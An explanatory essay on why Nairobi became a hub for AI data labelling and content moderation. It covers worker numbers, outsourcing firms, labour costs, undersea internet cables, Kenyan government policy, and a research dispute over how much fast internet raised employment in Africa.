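# Why Nairobi became a hub for AI data labelling and content moderation

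## Data labelling, content moderation and the size of the work in Nairobi

Nairobi, the capital of Kenya, is one of the main places in Africa where people prepare data for artificial intelligence (AI) systems and check what users post on social media. Companies including Meta and OpenAI have used Kenyan workers for these tasks through outsourcing firms, which hold the contracts and manage the workers.

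Most "data work" is either data labelling or content moderation. Data labelling, also called annotation, means marking text, images, audio or video so that an AI system can learn from it or be tested on it. Content moderation means reviewing users' posts and removing those that break a platform's rules. The term also covers smaller jobs, such as transcribing speech or judging the quality of an AI system's answers. A draft policy from Kenya's ICT ministry covers "AI quality evaluators" as well as moderators and annotators, according to ITWeb Africa's *Kenya sets standards for AI workers*.

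### What the workers do

Charles River Analytics, a US robotics firm, needed an AI system that could spot whales so that its unmanned vessels would not hit them. The Star's *Can Kenya attract the outsourcing jobs of the AI future?* reports that part of the work went to CloudFactory, an outsourcing firm with an office in a Nairobi suburb. In this kind of labelling, a worker checks each picture of the sea for a whale and draws a box around any that appears. After some thousands of pictures, the system has enough examples to learn what a whale looks like, and the engineers can hold back another batch of labelled pictures to test its accuracy. CloudFactory's workers have also labelled medical X-rays, damaged roofs (for insurers) and forest cover.

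Engineers call the marked answers "ground truth". *Discipline and Label* (Smart, Wang and colleagues, 2024) objects that this truth is a human consensus that mostly follows the client's definitions. The objection hardly matters for labelling whales, but it matters a good deal for judging whether a comment is hateful, because two careful people from different countries may disagree.

Content moderation often requires judgement. Suppose the next item in a moderator's queue is a video of a beating. The moderator has to watch enough of it to know what it is, work out which rule applies, if any, and then leave the post up or take it down. A platform might allow the footage as news but forbid it with a cheering caption. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026) stresses how often real posts fall outside the written guidelines, particularly when those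 guidelines were written with English-speaking Western users in mind.

Data labelling and content moderation overlap. Each decision to remove a post is also a label, and platforms use these decisions to train software that detects bad posts. Pidoux and colleagues surveyed 81 current and former data workers. Of the 78 who were moderators, 18 had also done labelling. Labelling is also not always gentler than moderation. Koebler (2026) interviewed Michael Geoffrey Asia in Nairobi for *'AI Is African Intelligence'*. Asia spent eight hours a day annotating pornography frame by frame.

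Clients outsource this work instead of hiring the workers themselves partly to save money, since wages in Kenya are a fraction of those in the United States. Mwanaspoti's *AI giants face new minimum pay, mental healthcare rule in Kenya* gives another reason, which is that outsourcing puts legal distance between the technology company and the workers. It is hard to tell from outside whether clients seek that distance or merely benefit from it, but Meta has relied on it, arguing in Kenya that it was not the moderators' direct employer. Outsourcing is also practical, because a client may need several hundred labellers for one project and none for the next, and an outsourcing firm already has the offices, recruiters and supervisors to handle that.

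Contracting out service work to another firm is called business process outsourcing, or BPO. BPO is a much older and broader business than data work. It also includes call centres, payroll and insurance claims, which makes data workers harder to count.

### From the client to the worker and back

In a typical project, such as the whale labelling, the client owns the pictures and the model and writes the instructions on what counts as a whale, how tightly to draw the box, and what to do when a picture shows a fin and a lot of spray. The outsourcing firm signs the contract, recruits and trains the workers, and splits the pictures into batches. Supervisors hand out the batches and monitor the workers' pace. One manager told Pidoux and colleagues about having to enforce a quota of 50 tasks a day and put direct pressure on the team to meet it.

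A quality analyst then checks a sample of the finished work and sends back what is wrong. Mophat Okinyi, a co-author of the Pidoux study, worked as both labeller and quality analyst between 2019 and 2022 at Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm with a large Nairobi operation. For harder judgements, the firm may give the same item to several people and compare their answers. These checks are good at catching carelessness but much worse at catching bad instructions, because people who follow the same poor instruction will agree with one another and, as Smart and colleagues point out, labellers seldom have any channel for questioning the categories.

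The firm delivers the accepted labels, and the client's engineers train the model, see where it still fails and order more labels, perhaps with revised instructions. Moderation follows the same steps, except that there is no final delivery because posts keep arriving. Each decision takes effect on the platform, and analysts re-judge some of the decisions.

The client pays the firm and the firm pays the worker, so the worker may never deal with the client. Joan Kinyua is the founding president of the Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan workers' group. In *Human Capital* (2026), she says she wants labellers to know whom they work for and what technology they are helping to build. Confidentiality agreements make this difficult. In the Pidoux survey, 42 of the 63 workers who answered a question about problems at work listed strict confidentiality.

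Some of this work happens in a delivery centre, an office where an outsourcing firm's employees work under supervision. Sama's is in Sameer Business Park, near Nairobi's main airport. Other work is done through a labour platform, a website that distributes tasks to remote workers, usually independent contractors paid by the task. Kenyans have used platforms such as Appen and Remotasks. Software does most of the managing on a platform, whereas workers in a delivery centre have a human boss. In Asia's second job, for example, he posed as AI sex chatbots, and an algorithm assigned the persona he had to adopt.

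Employees and platform workers also differ in legal status. Kenya's Ministry of Labour and Social Protection explains in its draft *National Policy on Business Process Outsourcing* (2025) that the Employment Act of 2007 covers people with a contract *of* service. Platform workers usually have a contract *for* services, so the Act doesn't cover them and they lack the usual rights to injury compensation or collective bargaining.

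In practice, firms mix the two models. CloudFactory had 130 staff and 3,000 freelancers in 2025. Of 67 workers who told Pidoux and colleagues in a questionnaire where they worked, 37 worked only on site, 27 split their time and 3 were fully remote. But a content moderators' union circulated the questionnaire through its own network, so the answers provide useful evidence about delivery centres and almost none about platforms.

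### How many people do it

No official count of Nairobi's data workers exists. What exists is a handful of figures for larger groups that include them.

The consultancy Genesis put the number of outsourcing employees in Kenya at about 35,000 in July 2025, according to The Star. Invest Kenya, the government's investment agency, gives about 36,000 for 2025 in *Business Process Outsourcing (BPO) investment opportunity in Kenya* (2026), which draws partly on Genesis's data. The agency's figure is for "global business services", which includes IT consulting and cloud services as well as BPO. The same document puts Kenya's share of Africa's outsourcing workforce at 33%, which must be a misprint for 3.3%. Africa has about 1.1 million such workers, and the agency gave the share as 3.3% a few months earlier in *Investment opportunities in Kenya for Business Process Outsourcing (BPO)* (2025).

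Robles reports in *Kenya Launches BPO Alliance to Create 100,000 Jobs, Boost Global Competitiveness* that Genesis acts as secretariat to the Outsourcing Alliance of Kenya, which four firms (CCI, CloudFactory, Teleperformance and Sama) set up to press for policy reforms. That role probably gives Genesis a better view of company payrolls than most outsiders have, but it also gives it a reason to want the industry to look substantial.

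The ICT ministry said in 2025 that the BPO sector had created 19,650 jobs, against a target of 10,000, according to allAfrica's *Remote Work 2.0* (2026). This doesn't necessarily contradict Genesis's estimate, because the number of jobs created over a period can differ from the number of people employed at a given moment. In January 2025, officials said the sector had "recently" created over 40,000 jobs, according to Xinhua's *40,000 jobs created in Kenya's business process outsourcing sector* (2025). That is harder to reconcile, because the figure exceeds Genesis's estimate of the entire workforce. The officials may have meant total employment, or included freelancers.

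Each of these figures includes call centres and other services. CCI alone has around 5,500 employees in Kenya, about 15% of the 36,000, and its main business is answering calls for companies such as US airlines, banks and retailers. Teleperformance's 1,800 employees do both customer service and content moderation. Invest Kenya publishes no separate total for AI data services because it considers them to cut across the other sub-sectors. Subtracting the call centres would not give a reliable total either. Union members told Pidoux and colleagues that some firms describe all their work as "call centre services", and that a person whose contract reads "customer service representative" may also be labelling data and moderating posts.

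Nzomo (2026) reports in *BPO giant Samasource to cut over 1,000 jobs after Meta ends contract* that Sama announced 1,108 redundancies at its Nairobi centre, so the centre had at least that many workers before April 2026. Adding CloudFactory's staff and freelancers and all of Teleperformance's employees brings the total to about 6,000. This total is rough because it mixes different dates, includes some people who only answer phones, and omits every firm that publishes no figures. Still, it suggests that data workers at the known firms number in the thousands.

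The number of platform workers is especially uncertain. The labour ministry's draft policy cites an estimate of 1.2 million gig workers in Kenya, but it also discusses platform work as ranging from small online tasks to taxi driving and beauty services. Koebler found that nearly everyone he spoke to in Nairobi had done data labelling or moderation, or knew somebody who had. His Uber driver was also a labeller. Kinyua believes AI may now be the biggest employer of young Kenyans. About a million people turn 18 in Kenya each year, so 36,000 outsourcing jobs of all kinds are too few to make that true. Platform work could conceivably provide enough jobs, but nobody has measured its size.

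The gap in the figures is understandable. The labour ministry concedes that Kenya's national statistics do not properly incorporate BPO data. Smart and colleagues say companies often treat their numbers of annotators as proprietary. Workers can also be hard to find. The Data Labelers Association gained 800 members within months of its founding in early 2025, but one of its founders says in WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers* that most keep their membership secret because they fear the platforms.

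All these totals are for Kenya as a whole, not just Nairobi. The difference is probably small for delivery centres, since the big ones named here are in the capital or on its outskirts. Freelancers are more scattered. In an International Labour Organization survey reported by allAfrica, 44% of the online freelancers surveyed lived in Nairobi and 10% in Nakuru, the next most common city.

### The firms behind the work

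The firms are a little easier to count than the workers. Between August 2024 and March 2025, Pidoux and colleagues, a team of academics and members of the African Content Moderators Union, mapped 17 of them. They started with companies where union members had worked or knew people who had, and filled in the details from corporate websites. Six of the firms have their headquarters in Africa, five in North America, four in Europe, and one each in the Middle East and South-east Asia. Ten currently operate in Africa, across 43 of the continent's 55 countries, and their clients are mostly American and European.

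The list of firms is valuable, and nothing comparable existed before, but its "company size" figures need more caution. The largest is for Africashore, at 3,047,956 employees. This cannot be a staff count, because only 1.1 million people work in outsourcing in the whole of Africa. Majorel Kenya, an outsourcing firm that moderated TikTok videos, is listed with 82,000 employees, more than double Genesis's estimate for all outsourcing firms in Kenya. Teleperformance Nigeria is listed with 410,000. The Majorel and Teleperformance figures look like worldwide totals for the parent groups, but the Africashore figure is harder to explain.

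More importantly, the map shows how far data work has spread across Africa but not how concentrated it is. It records where firms operate, so a country with a dozen remote workers can look much like one with several thousand in delivery centres. The questionnaire cannot show concentration either. Of the 66 respondents who gave a location, 62 were in Kenya, but that may reflect whom the union could reach.

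### Why Nairobi?

The headcount data are too poor to establish whether Nairobi is a hub, so the case for calling it one rests on the firms that chose it and the contracts they brought there. Internet access and people who need work don't by themselves explain why so much of the work went to Nairobi, because many African cities have both. Low wages don't explain it either, since Invest Kenya's own comparison shows lower call-centre wages in Ghana and Rwanda.

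One explanation is that Kenya had educated English speakers whom clients could hire for far less than workers at home. Another is that Nairobi benefited from undersea internet cables and a government that set out to build an outsourcing industry. A third is that the trained workers and experienced managers at a few early firms, including Sama, made Nairobi the easy choice for the firms that followed. The last, favoured by many of the workers' advocates, is that people with few other job options and little legal protection were in no position to refuse the terms on offer.

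## The case that wages and skills drew the work

Kenyan officials, consultants and outsourcing managers mostly say the work came to Nairobi because educated English speakers in Kenya work for low wages. They add that Kenya has too few good jobs for these workers and that older outsourcing countries have been getting more expensive.

The argument predates the AI boom. In 2009 the Kenyan government commissioned the consultancy McKinsey to find Kenya's niche in the outsourcing market. McKinsey pointed to call centres, citing Kenyans' neutral English accents and the large number of graduates, as Mann and Graham recount in *The Domestic Turn* (2015). An industry adviser told them in a 2012 interview that India and the Philippines were reaching saturation and that firms there could not keep their staff, so clients wanted a new source of workers.

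The pitch has hardly changed since. In 2026, Invest Kenya still lists "neutral accents" among the country's advantages, along with a time zone that suits Europe. *Kenya's BPO Boom* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), also cites English, competitive costs and the time zone. A report by the news agency AFP in Malaysia's The Star adds that rising wages in India and the Philippines are pushing firms towards Africa.

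### What a usable label costs

Hourly pay is a poor guide to what a client ends up paying, because some workers are faster than others and some make fewer mistakes. A better measure is the cost of one label that the client accepts:

cost per accepted label = (w(1 + h) + s) / (n × a)

Here w is hourly pay, h is the overhead rate (spending on supervisors, trainers and quality analysts per dollar of pay), and s is the hourly cost of the workstation (desk, computer, power and internet). The worker produces n labels an hour, and the client accepts a share a of them.

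In an invented example, a worker earns $2 an hour, overheads add 50% to that, and the workstation costs $1 an hour, so an hour of work costs the firm $4. The worker produces 60 labels an hour and the client accepts 95% of them, or 57. Each accepted label therefore costs about 7 cents.

If a second city pays $1.50 an hour and everything else is the same, an hour costs $3.25 there and a label about 5.7 cents. Pay is 25% lower, but the label is only 19% cheaper because the workstation costs the same in both places. The second city loses its advantage if its acceptance rate falls below about 77%, or if its workers are just as accurate but produce fewer than 49 labels an hour.

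This is why skills and supervision can matter as much as pay. A firm whose clients accept only 80% of its labels might do better to hire another supervisor than to cut wages. In the invented example, spending an extra 20 cents an hour on supervision pays for itself once acceptance rises above 84%. Checking also gets cheaper as workers improve. A manager at Pangea3, an outsourcing firm, describes checking all of the work at first and then only 20–30% of it, in the Rockefeller Foundation's *The Case for Impact Sourcing* (2014). (Impact sourcing is outsourcing that deliberately hires poor or disadvantaged people.)

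Staff turnover matters for the same reason. Say a new labeller needs 80 paid hours of training, at the same $4 an hour. The training adds 32 cents to the cost of each hour she works if she leaves after 1,000 hours, but only 8 cents if she stays for 4,000.

Kenya appears to do well on staff turnover. The consultancy Everest Group, collecting data for the Rockefeller Foundation, put annual turnover at 15–25% in ordinary Kenyan outsourcing firms in 2014, against 60–70% in India. Invest Kenya's more recent figure for customer service is 15–20%. The agency exists to attract investors and so has a reason to report a low number, but its estimate is close to Everest's.

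The formula probably understates the value of careful work because it counts only the effort wasted on a bad label. A bad label that the checkers miss ends up in the training data, where it may cost the client much more than 7 cents. The formula fits moderation less well, since a wrong decision takes effect at once.

### Graduates and the shortage of formal jobs

A youth unemployment rate of 67% often appears in articles about Kenyan data work. The figure comes from the Federation of Kenya Employers, which applies it to people aged 15 to 34 and puts national unemployment at 12.7%.

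These two figures can't be based on the same definition of unemployment. Even if every Kenyan over 34 had a job, a 67% rate among the young would give 12.7% overall only if the young made up less than a fifth of the labour force. The federation puts them at 35% of the population. So the 67% must include many more people than those who are looking for work and can't find it, perhaps everyone without a formal job.

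The official rate is far lower. It counts people as unemployed only if they have no job, have looked for one in the past four weeks and could start now. Statista's *Unemployment rate in Kenya as of Q4 2022, by age group* puts the rate on that basis at 4.9% for the whole labour force at the end of 2022, 10.9% for ages 15 to 19, and higher still for ages 20 to 24. For 2024, ProfitBridge's *Kenya Youth Unemployment Rate* gives 11.93% for people aged 15 to 24, also counting only those available for work and seeking it. *Policy dialogue calls for a new approach to youth employment in Kenya* (Ngaira, Ndanu and Magero, 2026) puts youth unemployment above 35%, which again suggests a wider definition.

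The strict unemployment rate is also misleading because, as People Daily's *Labour Day reality check* points out, Kenya's statisticians count any activity that earns income as employment. A graduate who sells phone covers at a bus stop is therefore employed. The scarcity of formal jobs is more useful for explaining wages.

Kenya gained 822,100 jobs in 2025, according to the Kenyan newspaper The Star (2026), but more than 87% of them were informal, leaving fewer than 107,000 formal ones. In 2024 the formal economy added only 78,600 jobs, while between 800,000 and a million young people enter the labour market each year, as Ngaira and colleagues report. Kenya's universities alone produce over 130,000 graduates a year, according to DevelopmentAid's *Africa's BPO boom*. Some of them will take jobs that older workers leave, so the shortage is slightly less severe than these numbers suggest, but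 there are clearly not enough formal jobs.

The shortage lowers the minimum pay a graduate will accept, known as the reservation wage. Suppose a graduate has a one-in-five chance of getting an office job this year at $600 a month, and will otherwise earn $120 a month from informal work. On average, holding out is worth $216 a month (a fifth of $600 plus four-fifths of $120), so a labelling job at $250 looks better. If her chance of the office job were one in two, holding out would be worth $360 and she would probably turn the labelling job down. These numbers are also invented, but graduates do face this choice. Condia's *OpenAI and Meta's AI outsourced jobs in Kenya* reports that Naftali Wambalo, who has a mathematics degree, ended up labelling data.

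Where many graduates lack formal work, a firm can pay less and still hire someone who reads instructions carefully. Normally, cutting pay means hiring less able people.

However, a degree does not guarantee the right skills. In *The Internet and Business Process Outsourcing in East Africa*, Mann, Graham and Friederici (2014) drew on 102 interviews in Kenya and Rwanda and found skill gaps even in work the industry regards as low-skilled. Universities were not filling the gaps, so firms trained their own staff, which raised their costs. Some Kenyan firms even sent large or complicated projects on to India because it was cheaper than doing them in Kenya.

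### Kenya's prices against its competitors'

Public data on what data labelling costs in different cities are hard to find. The nearest substitute is Invest Kenya's comparison of call centres by seat price, which is the full monthly cost of one staffed workstation. The agency published the comparison in September 2025 and again in March 2026, but the numbers come from a 2024 industry benchmark.

| Country | Agent, foreign clients (monthly pay) | Team leader (monthly pay) | Quality coach (monthly pay) | Seat price (monthly) |
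|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | $336 | $629 | $491 | $870–1,160 |
| India | $220 | $368 | $350 | $690–940 |
| Philippines | $340 | $533 | $446 | $880–1,190 |
| Egypt | $264 | $437 | $395 | $770–1,080 |
| South Africa | $489 | $625 | $528 | $1,140–1,510 |
| Ghana | $190 | $360 | $340 | not given |
| Rwanda | $196 | $315 | $300 | not given |

In the United States the same seat costs $4,920–6,890. The gap is so large that label quality hardly affects which country is cheaper. Assuming Kenyan and American workers label at the same speed and 95% of American labels pass, Nairobi would still be cheaper per accepted label if four out of five of its labels were rejected. Wages explain very well why this work leaves rich countries.

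Wages are a much weaker explanation for why the work goes to Kenya in particular. India costs about a fifth less per seat, Egypt also costs less, and the Philippines costs about the same. Rising Indian wages may have made clients more willing to look elsewhere, but India is still cheaper than Kenya.

Invest Kenya's *Invest in Kenya's BPO Sector* advertises labour costs 17% to 59% below "competing markets", but the agency's longer document shows that the comparison is with South Africa, the most expensive country listed.

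Kenya's supervisors are expensive as well. A Kenyan team leader earns slightly more than a South African one and nearly twice as much as a Rwandan one. Experienced supervisors may be in short supply, or Kenyan ones may be better and firms pay more for them. Either way, firms in Nairobi are unlikely to save money on the overhead rate in the formula.

I would not rely too heavily on any single figure in the table, because another page of the same document lists an Egyptian agent's pay as $110 a month, less than half the figure above. It also lists two management grades in Kenya at $325 and $420, both far below the $629 in the table.

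An agent in Ghana earns $146 a month less than one in Kenya, a difference of 43%. But pay is only about a third of the price of a Kenyan seat, so moving the seat to Ghana would save roughly 14% if nothing else differed. Nairobi's workers could offset that by producing about 17% more accepted labels, which is a plausible advantage for an experienced workforce over a new one. However, Ghana's cheaper supervisors would increase the saving somewhat, and nobody seems to have measured whether Nairobi's workers are that much more productive.

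A price from 2024 also cannot explain why a firm chose Nairobi ten or fifteen years earlier, when prices may have been different. The Rockefeller Foundation's 2014 report put a year of English-language impact sourcing at $12,500–13,500 per worker in Kenya and $22,000–24,000 in Ghana. If those figures are right, Ghana was then the more expensive option, which makes low cost a more plausible reason for choosing Nairobi over Accra at the time. Differences in methods and exchange rates may account for part of the reversal by 2024.

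Cost doesn't explain why clients would choose Kenya over India. In 2014, outsourcing routine English paperwork cost $14,000–15,000 per worker in Kenya and $10,000–11,000 in India. Those figures leave out set-up, travel and expatriate staff, which probably cost more in a country where a client has never worked before.

### English, accents and the time zone

Workers' accents matter in call centres but make no difference to tasks such as drawing boxes around whales in images. Advocates of Kenyan outsourcing seem to have carried the argument about accents over from the call-centre business to data work without much thought.

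Labellers have to follow long written instructions in English, and moderators have to catch sarcasm and threats. Invest Kenya counts 642,000 Kenyans with English at level B2 (roughly upper-intermediate) or above and calls this the third-largest such group in Africa. But the comparison covers only six countries and leaves out Nigeria, the continent's most populous. The 642,000 are drawn from the whole workforce, so many presumably have jobs already. WeeTracker's *African Markets Shake Up Top-Tier Outsourcing, Challenging Asia's Grip* gives Kenya, Ghana and Nigeria the same English score, 90 out of 100.

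Swahili may explain the choice of Nairobi better than English does. Platforms need Swahili speakers to moderate Swahili posts, and Invest Kenya mentions Kenyan involvement in a Swahili speech dataset for Mozilla's Common Voice project. But Tanzania also has many Swahili speakers, and the language doesn't explain why an American company would send English text or pictures of roofs to Nairobi.

Kenya's time zone gives it an edge over Asia for British or German clients who want to talk to a supervisor during the day. Kenya is three hours ahead of Greenwich, so if everyone works nine to five, Nairobi shares five working hours with London in winter and six in summer. India shares two and a half in winter and three and a half in summer, and Manila shares one at most. Everest Group's *Strategic Horizons Mapping The CXM Outsourcing Landscape* (2024), which the outsourcing firm CCI distributes, claims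 the same advantage for Africa as a whole.

The time-zone argument applies to Africa generally rather than to Nairobi in particular. Accra, Lagos, Kigali and Johannesburg all share more of London's working day than Nairobi does. The clients that made Nairobi's data work famous, Meta and OpenAI, are in California, where the nine-to-five day doesn't overlap with Kenya's at all. Labelling can usually wait until morning, and although moderation often can't, a platform that needs cover around the clock will need night shifts somewhere.

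### Does any of this single out Nairobi?

A shortage of good jobs is not unique to Kenya either. Rwanda's youth unemployment was 14.7% in 2025, according to the National Institute of Statistics of Rwanda's *Labour Force Survey*. Age bands and survey methods vary, so this figure shouldn't be used to rank the two countries, but Rwanda clearly has young people looking for work. Africa Check's *Data doesn't back media claim Kenya has East Africa's highest youth unemployment* rejected the claim that Kenya's rate was the highest in the region. The Rockefeller Foundation put the number of unemployed Kenyans with secondary or higher education at 700,000 to 1 million in 2012, fewer than in Egypt or South Africa.

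The evidence that fits this explanation least well comes from Kenya itself. If wages and skills were enough, Kenyan-owned outsourcing firms should have won plenty of foreign contracts, because they could hire from the same pool of workers as everyone else. But by 2013 most of those that Mann and Graham studied had more Kenyan clients than foreign ones. The exceptions were the new impact-sourcing companies, such as Samasource (now Sama), which had American offices and staff who could meet clients in person. Mann and Graham thought that labour costs and the price of internet access still held Kenya back, but that distance from clients and their networks was perhaps the bigger obstacle.

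Nairobi probably would not have attracted this work if its graduates had been scarce or as expensive to hire as Londoners. But several other cities also seem to have had enough graduates at low enough wages, and some of them were cheaper than Nairobi.

The argument could still be right if Nairobi's workers were faster, more accurate or more likely to stay, by enough to make up for their higher pay. To find out, someone would need to give the same labelling job, with the same instructions, to teams in Nairobi, Accra, Kigali and an Indian city, and record pay, overheads, speed, the share of labels accepted and staff turnover in each. If accepted labels cost least in Nairobi, the case would be much stronger. If they cost more there than elsewhere and clients still chose Nairobi, something else must have drawn them.

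Even that experiment would measure today's workers, who have had years of practice. Better evidence would be the bids that clients compared when they first sent work to Kenya, and the acceptance rates from those early projects. Outsourcing firms and their clients may still have these records, but they have little reason to publish numbers that a competitor could use to undercut them.

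## The case that internet cables and government plans drew the work

Foreign clients have little use for graduates and low wages without a way to send the work back and forth. Until 2009 East Africa had no link to the world's fibre-optic network, so Kenyan firms relied on satellites. They paid as much as $1,700 a month for bandwidth that cost Indian and Filipino firms $250, according to Mann and Graham, who interviewed 49 outsourcing managers, policymakers and others in 2012 and 2013.

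The infrastructure argument is that undersea cables removed this handicap, and that the Kenyan government was ready to take advantage because it had already made outsourcing a national priority. Kenyan politicians and businesspeople made this argument while the cables were still on their way. But it does not easily explain why Kenya's leading outsourcing firms, which had almost no Kenyan clients before the cables arrived, had mostly Kenyan clients four years later.

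### Outsourcing by satellite

Some of Kenya's first outsourcing took place in internet cafés. In the early 2000s a few cafés took on small jobs after hours from websites such as guru.com and Elance. One two-person business, founded in 2002 to do online research for foreign clients, had 17 staff by 2006. Nik Nesbitt, a Kenyan who had been working abroad, founded the call-centre company KenCall in 2005, and in 2008 it won the award for best non-European call centre at the industry's biggest trade show. Several other firms grew to between 100 and 500 workers.

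So satellite links made the work more expensive in Kenya but didn't shut the country out of the market. The invented example in the previous section put an hour of labelling at $4 and an accepted label at about 7 cents. Suppose 20 workers share one unit of bandwidth and each works 160 hours a month. The connection then costs 8 cents per working hour at the Indian price and 53 cents at the Kenyan one. Adding the 45-cent difference to the $4 raises the cost of a label by 11%, to 7.8 cents. An American label would still cost far more, but a client comparing Nairobi with Bangalore might well notice the difference.

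Satellites also add a delay. Conventional communications satellites orbit about 36,000 kilometres up, and a signal takes roughly a quarter of a second to get there and back down, so a caller waits at least half a second for an answer to begin. That delay is a nuisance in a sales call but makes no difference to someone labelling images. The old connection was therefore a bigger problem for call centres, which Kenya was then trying to attract, than it would have been for labelling.

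### Four cables and a national plan

SEACOM, a private cable with largely South African backing, opened in 2009. The Kenyan government led the next one, TEAMS (The East African Marine System), with Kenyan internet providers and Etisalat, a telecoms company from the United Arab Emirates. EASSy, a project of mainly South African telecoms companies and development banks, followed in 2010, and LION2 in April 2012.

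The government had started promoting outsourcing well before any of them opened. In 2007 it made the industry one of six pillars of growth in Vision 2030, its plan to turn Kenya into a middle-income country. Mann and colleagues report that about 4,000 people worked in outsourcing at the time, and the plan envisaged at least 20,000 direct jobs. It also called for a 7,500-seat outsourcing park at Athi River, outside Nairobi, in an export processing zone (an area where exporters get tax breaks). In 2008 a new agency, the Kenya ICT Board, promoted Kenyan outsourcing at conferences and trade shows around the world.

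To help firms survive until the cables arrived, the government spent 78 million shillings, about $920,000, subsidising their satellite bandwidth. The money came from a World Bank programme meant to put government services online. If the subsidy had covered the whole gap between Kenyan and Indian prices, it would have paid for only about 53 units of bandwidth for a year, enough for roughly a thousand workers at 20 to a unit.

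The subsidy also attracted firms that were unlikely to succeed. Paul Kukubo, then head of the ICT Board, said in 2009 that many applicants were new businesses whose real problem was not understanding the industry. Established companies complained that these newcomers were damaging Kenya's reputation.

### Why the foreign contracts didn't come

One manager at a large Kenyan firm remembered thinking that the country already had the people and the policies, "and now we've got fibre. What else is missing?"

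One problem was that Kenya's firms were small. Another manager, whose company was close to bankruptcy, had eight people working by day and four at night. Kenya's bigger firms had around a hundred on each shift, while a colleague who visited India had seen thousands. If a manager, a generator and a backup internet link cost $3,000 a month in total, that is $150 a seat for a firm with 20 seats and $1.50 for one with 2,000. A real firm with 2,000 seats would need more than one manager, but the small firm would still be at a large disadvantage. Clients also wanted a supplier that could grow and wouldn't go bust. Small firms needed more staff to win big contracts, but workers left for other jobs when business was slow, so the firms couldn't keep extra staff without those contracts.

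Kenyan managers also lacked contacts. Typically an Indian or American company with offices near the client won the contract, split it up and passed parts of it to Kenyan firms. Some managers suspected that they were getting the parts nobody else wanted. Inexperienced managers struggled to tell whether a job would make money, and an Indian partner had talked the nearly bankrupt firm into customer service work that it could not do at a profit.

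When some Kenyan firms failed, the others suffered too, because clients who knew little about Kenya judged its companies as a group. At a 2013 focus group, managers proposed an accreditation scheme to keep out amateurs.

The cables also arrived during a global recession, and bandwidth prices fell less than firms had hoped. Many managers blamed their firms' struggles on Barack Obama, who attacked offshoring in his 2008 and 2012 campaigns. Mann and Graham think this may have hurt Kenya more than India, because a new destination needs its first clients to recommend it publicly, while an established one can keep getting work quietly. That is plausible, though managers of struggling firms have an obvious reason to blame American politics. At least two Kenyan outsourcing companies had closed by the end of 2008, before the first cable opened and before Obama took office.

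### The turn to Kenyan clients

Managers whose clients had been almost all foreign in 2009 estimated that the foreign share had fallen to 20–40% by 2013. Their estimates count clients rather than revenue, so a firm with one large American contract and four small Kenyan ones would report 20%. But Mann and Graham heard about the same decline across their sample, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that bandwidth was the main thing holding Kenya back.

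The cables were partly responsible for the change. Better connections within Kenya made it easier for banks, hospitals and government offices to hand work to an outside firm. Domestic contracts also gave Kenyan firms local experience to show foreign clients, who had begun asking for it. At the same time, the cables made it easier for foreign companies to sell their services in Kenya and for Kenyan firms to send work to India.

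The government also changed course. By 2012 the ICT Board had moved from outsourcing to broader IT services, including software, and the planned park had become Konza City, a much grander technology development. Bitange Ndemo, the ICT ministry's former top civil servant, said in 2013 that it had been "pointless to continue marketing Kenya abroad" when there was enough work at home.

Many managers wanted the government to bring in large Indian outsourcing companies, even though these would compete with their own firms. They expected the newcomers to bring existing clients and make Kenya look like a normal place to send work. Something similar happened, although the companies were not mainly Indian. Kenya had about 35,000 outsourcing employees by 2025, well above the Vision 2030 figure, and the four firms that founded the industry's lobbying alliance all came from abroad.

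A project in Kisumu, a city in western Kenya, had similar trouble finding clients. The Rockefeller Foundation and Enablis, a foundation that supports entrepreneurs, planned to help many people there start small outsourcing businesses for clients overseas. The participants had an internet connection, powerful sponsors, and training in India from an outsourcing company called RuralShores, but they didn't have enough foreign work. The organisers first merged the businesses into one company, because each was too small to compete, and then looked for local work, including from local government.

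The Kisumu project shows why contracts didn't spread around the country along with fibre. A client in California benefits from a second connected Kenyan city only if someone there can win its trust and deliver on time. But the project doesn't prove that Nairobi was a much better location, since small firms there were failing for similar reasons.

### Did fast internet create jobs?

Even if the results were disappointing for outsourcing, Hjort and Poulsen (2019) concluded in *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* that the cables increased employment more generally. They used surveys from 12 African countries, including Kenya, and relied on the different times at which ten undersea cables reached the continent between 2009 and 2012.

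Hjort and Poulsen used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares changes in two groups. Suppose employment near a fibre line rises from 60% to 68% after a cable arrives, while employment farther away rises from 58% to 62%. The estimated effect of the cable is the 8-point gain minus the 4-point gain, or 4 points. This estimate is valid only if employment in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the cable. They counted people as connected if they lived within about 560 metres of a national fibre line, and compared them with people farther away, up to 11 kilometres.

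In two sets of multi-country household surveys, employment rose by 4.6 and 7.7 percentage points more in connected places than in unconnected ones. In a South African labour survey, the difference was 2.2 points. Most of the growth was in skilled occupations, although less educated people also gained. Hjort and Poulsen, whose study appeared in a leading American Economic Association journal, also found more new firms and more exporting in the countries with company data, and little sign that connected places were taking jobs from elsewhere. The AEA's *Connecting Africa to the digital fastlane* (2019) suggested that fast internet might have been one of Africa's most effective job-creating policies.

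The most detailed challenge is Roodman (2024), a comment with the same title as the original paper, *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa*. David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thought the 560-metre boundary made little sense because Africa had 51 million wireless broadband subscriptions in 2012 and only 2 million wired ones, and a phone mast reaches much farther than 560 metres. The location data were also too imprecise for such a short distance. To protect people's privacy, one of the survey programmes shifts its recorded locations by up to 2 kilometres in towns and usually up to 5 in the countryside. In Hjort and Poulsen's mapping of another survey, the "connected" places had less 3G coverage than the comparison group (52% against 69%).

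Roodman corrected some errors in the samples and locations, then widened the connected zone to about 11 kilometres and compared it with the next 11 kilometres. He measured distance first from fibre lines and then from network nodes, the junctions where local connections branch off, because a line can pass a village without serving it. The table shows the estimated effect on employment in percentage points.

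| Survey | Original | After corrections | Wider zones, from lines | Wider zones, from nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic and Health Surveys | 4.6 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Afrobarometer | 7.7 | 0.6 | 3.8 | −2.6 |
| South African labour survey | 2.2 | 2.5 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Weighted average | 3.6 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The fall in the average from 3.6 to 2.6 would leave the original conclusion largely intact. The wider zones do most to weaken it, so the dispute is mainly about where to draw the line between connected and unconnected places. Roodman's case is stronger on that point, because the wider zones match actual broadband coverage more closely in both sets of household surveys and in the South African data.

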